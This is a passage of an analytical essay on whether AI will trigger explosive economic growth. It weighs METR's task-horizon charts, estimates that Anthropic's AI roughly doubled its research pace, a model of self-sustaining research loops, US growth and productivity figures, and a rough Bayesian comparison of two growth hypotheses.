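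METR also had too few long tasks. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse on work that required judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). For instance, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

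Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the charts mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. On real research tasks at OpenAI, the horizon for 80% success was far shorter, and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The companies reported these figures themselves, and Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, which develops Claude.

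The horizons are good evidence that AI is improving quickly at software, but weaker evidence about economic growth, because Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology also allows for such fast progress.

### AI's effect on AI research

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is more useful, because growth theory says that a loop of this kind could make growth accelerate. Until recently nearly all of it came from the developers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of these self-reported figures:

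- Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared AI's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
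- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster the next model arrives. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and the share of computing power measures spending, so it shows only that OpenAI expects the spending to be worthwhile.

Staff from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how fast its models were improving. They had access to benchmark scores, computing data and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the staff would not have been surprised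 by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks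 than other companies' models are.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for caution that METR gave. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without the unreleased models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

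Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much.

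Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In a report published in August, it described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The difference between just under two and about two is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

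In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure is right, the company could be progressing only twice as fast, because if people do 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the whole takes about half as long. Here too, the slow tasks limit overall progress, even in the industry that has automated most eagerly.

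### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Twice the speed is not yet an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it depends on the strength of a loop:

strength = return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI

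If the strength is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1, the improvements get smaller and the effect dies away.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI by its ECI score, which rises about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The loop is self-sustaining if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be self-sustaining only if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

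They have almost no direct evidence on this last number. As a rough check, they assume that AI gave engineers no benefit in February 2025 and the self-reported fourfold benefit 16 ECI points later. That is about 9% per point if the gain is spread evenly. They think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true value over this period was probably below that. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining, but they think it is getting stronger.

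At 9% a point, the loop's strength is a little under 0.6. Each improvement then leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. In their model, such a loop could eventually more than double the pace of progress, as long as researchers and computing power kept growing at their old rates. METR's later estimate therefore doesn't contradict theirs, since doubling the pace requires a strength of only 0.5 if the loop has had its full effect, and more than 0.5 if it hasn't yet.

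The result is sensitive to weak data. Anthropic's staff reported about twice as much benefit from the newest internal model as from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these reports are accurate, this would pass the 15% threshold as long as the new model is less than five ECI points better than Mythos 5. But a person's speed at their own tasks is a poor guide to the productivity of a whole research programme, which also needs experiments and computing power.

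Even a self-sustaining loop might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that raise output. AI could become extremely good at mathematics and code while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. The loop could also stop after a spurt. For example, AI can at most double the efficiency of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum. Shortages of computing power, data or money might also stop the loop, as might politics. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

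*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a different model. It shows that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop. Forecasters therefore have to measure the loop directly, because the speed of progress alone can't show whether the loop is self-amplifying.

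### Growth, productivity and investment

The economic figures look fairly ordinary. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of the trend, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. The rate was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

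Productivity is a better measure, because it excludes growth from people working more hours. In the third quarter, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. This improvement is real, but it began before companies had much useful AI, and it is smaller than the one that followed the spread of computers in the 1990s. Productivity also grew faster in 2024 (3.2%) than in 2025 (2.3%), according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), although AI improved a great deal in between.

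Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

AI shows up clearly in investment. Spending on information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). This spending adds to output while companies build data centres, whether or not the AI inside them later raises productivity. It shows that investors expect large revenues, but those could come from a successful general-purpose technology as well as from transformative AI.

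### Why ordinary growth settles little

Both hypotheses predict roughly the growth that the United States has now. If AI is like electricity, companies need decades to reorganise their work, and the largest gains might come in the 2060s, probably adding about a percentage point to growth for a decade or two. If AI will start a growth explosion, growth stays near its old rate until AI can do most tasks, because the tasks that humans still have to do limit it, and then rises quickly. The delay depends mainly on when such AI arrives and how fast companies can build the chips, power stations and robots it needs.

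In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky makes a similar point about progress towards transformative AI in general, comparing it to heating water from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The water shows no sign of bubbling, but it will boil at 212. Likewise, in January 2020, hospitals were not yet full, but COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially.

The comparison explains why ordinary growth is weak evidence against an explosion, but it depends on knowing the boiling point, and nobody knows how capable AI must be before growth takes off. The 15% threshold is an attempt to find that point for AI research, and no such estimate exists for the whole economy. If growth stays ordinary, it will become stronger evidence against an explosion over time. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth passes 6% by 2030, so forecasters who expect growth that fast will soon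 be able to check whether it is happening.

### Weighing the two hypotheses

The probabilities in the next table are rough judgements, meant to show how the evidence combines. Each is the chance of seeing the observation by late 2026 if the hypothesis at the top of the column is true.

| Observation | Normal growth | Faster growth | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons on software tasks double every seven months or faster | 50% | 80% | Faster growth, slightly |
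| AI does much worse on judgement and real work (partly self-reported) | 80% | 60% | Normal growth, slightly |
| Anthropic progresses about twice as fast, mostly because of AI (outside estimate from company data, largely redacted) | 20% | 50% | Faster growth |
| The research loop is too weak so far to sustain itself (relies on self-reported productivity) | 90% | 70% | Normal growth, slightly |
| American output and productivity grow at ordinary rates | 95% | 90% | Hardly either |
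| Nine in ten executives see no effect (self-reported) | 80% | 70% | Normal growth, very slightly |
| Investment in computing equipment grows very fast | 50% | 70% | Faster growth, slightly |

Dividing the faster-growth figure by the normal-growth figure in each row and multiplying the results gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of faster growth. This would move the person who began at 2% to 5%, and the one who began at 36% to 60%. They would still disagree, mainly because they counted past transitions differently.

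METR's estimate has more influence on the total than any other row. Someone who thinks AI would have only a 5% chance of doubling the pace of its own development under normal growth would use a ratio of 10 for that row instead of 2.5. The total then rises to about 11, and the two people end at 18% and 86%. Multiplying also treats the rows as independent, but the horizons and the ECI both draw on benchmarks of software tasks, so the rows that favour faster growth partly count the same progress twice.

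### Naming a cause and a date

These measurements are much better evidence about which technology would cause an acceleration than about whether one will happen. A chart of world output fits AI, emulated minds and cheap energy equally well as possible causes. But researchers have now measured AI speeding up the work that produces better AI, if only at one company and with wide uncertainty. Nobody has a comparable measurement for emulated minds or molecular manufacturing. Someone who knew nothing about the candidates, and so gave AI a one-in-seven chance of being the cause, now has good reason to move towards her friend's 80%.

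These measurements also give a rough idea of timing. If the horizon on software tasks was 16 hours in May 2026, reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. That would happen in mid-2030 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in September 2028 if it doubles every four. By comparison, Hanson's growth modes gave dates from 1976 to 2120.

But the two dates are for well-specified software tasks, and Naam's evidence suggests that real work will take longer. AI that could do a year of programming would still have to learn to do research that requires judgement, and companies would have to put it to use. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its view had changed several times during the investigation. Forecasters can therefore usefully predict what AI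 will do in software over the next few years, but can say much less about when, or whether, it will change world economic growth.
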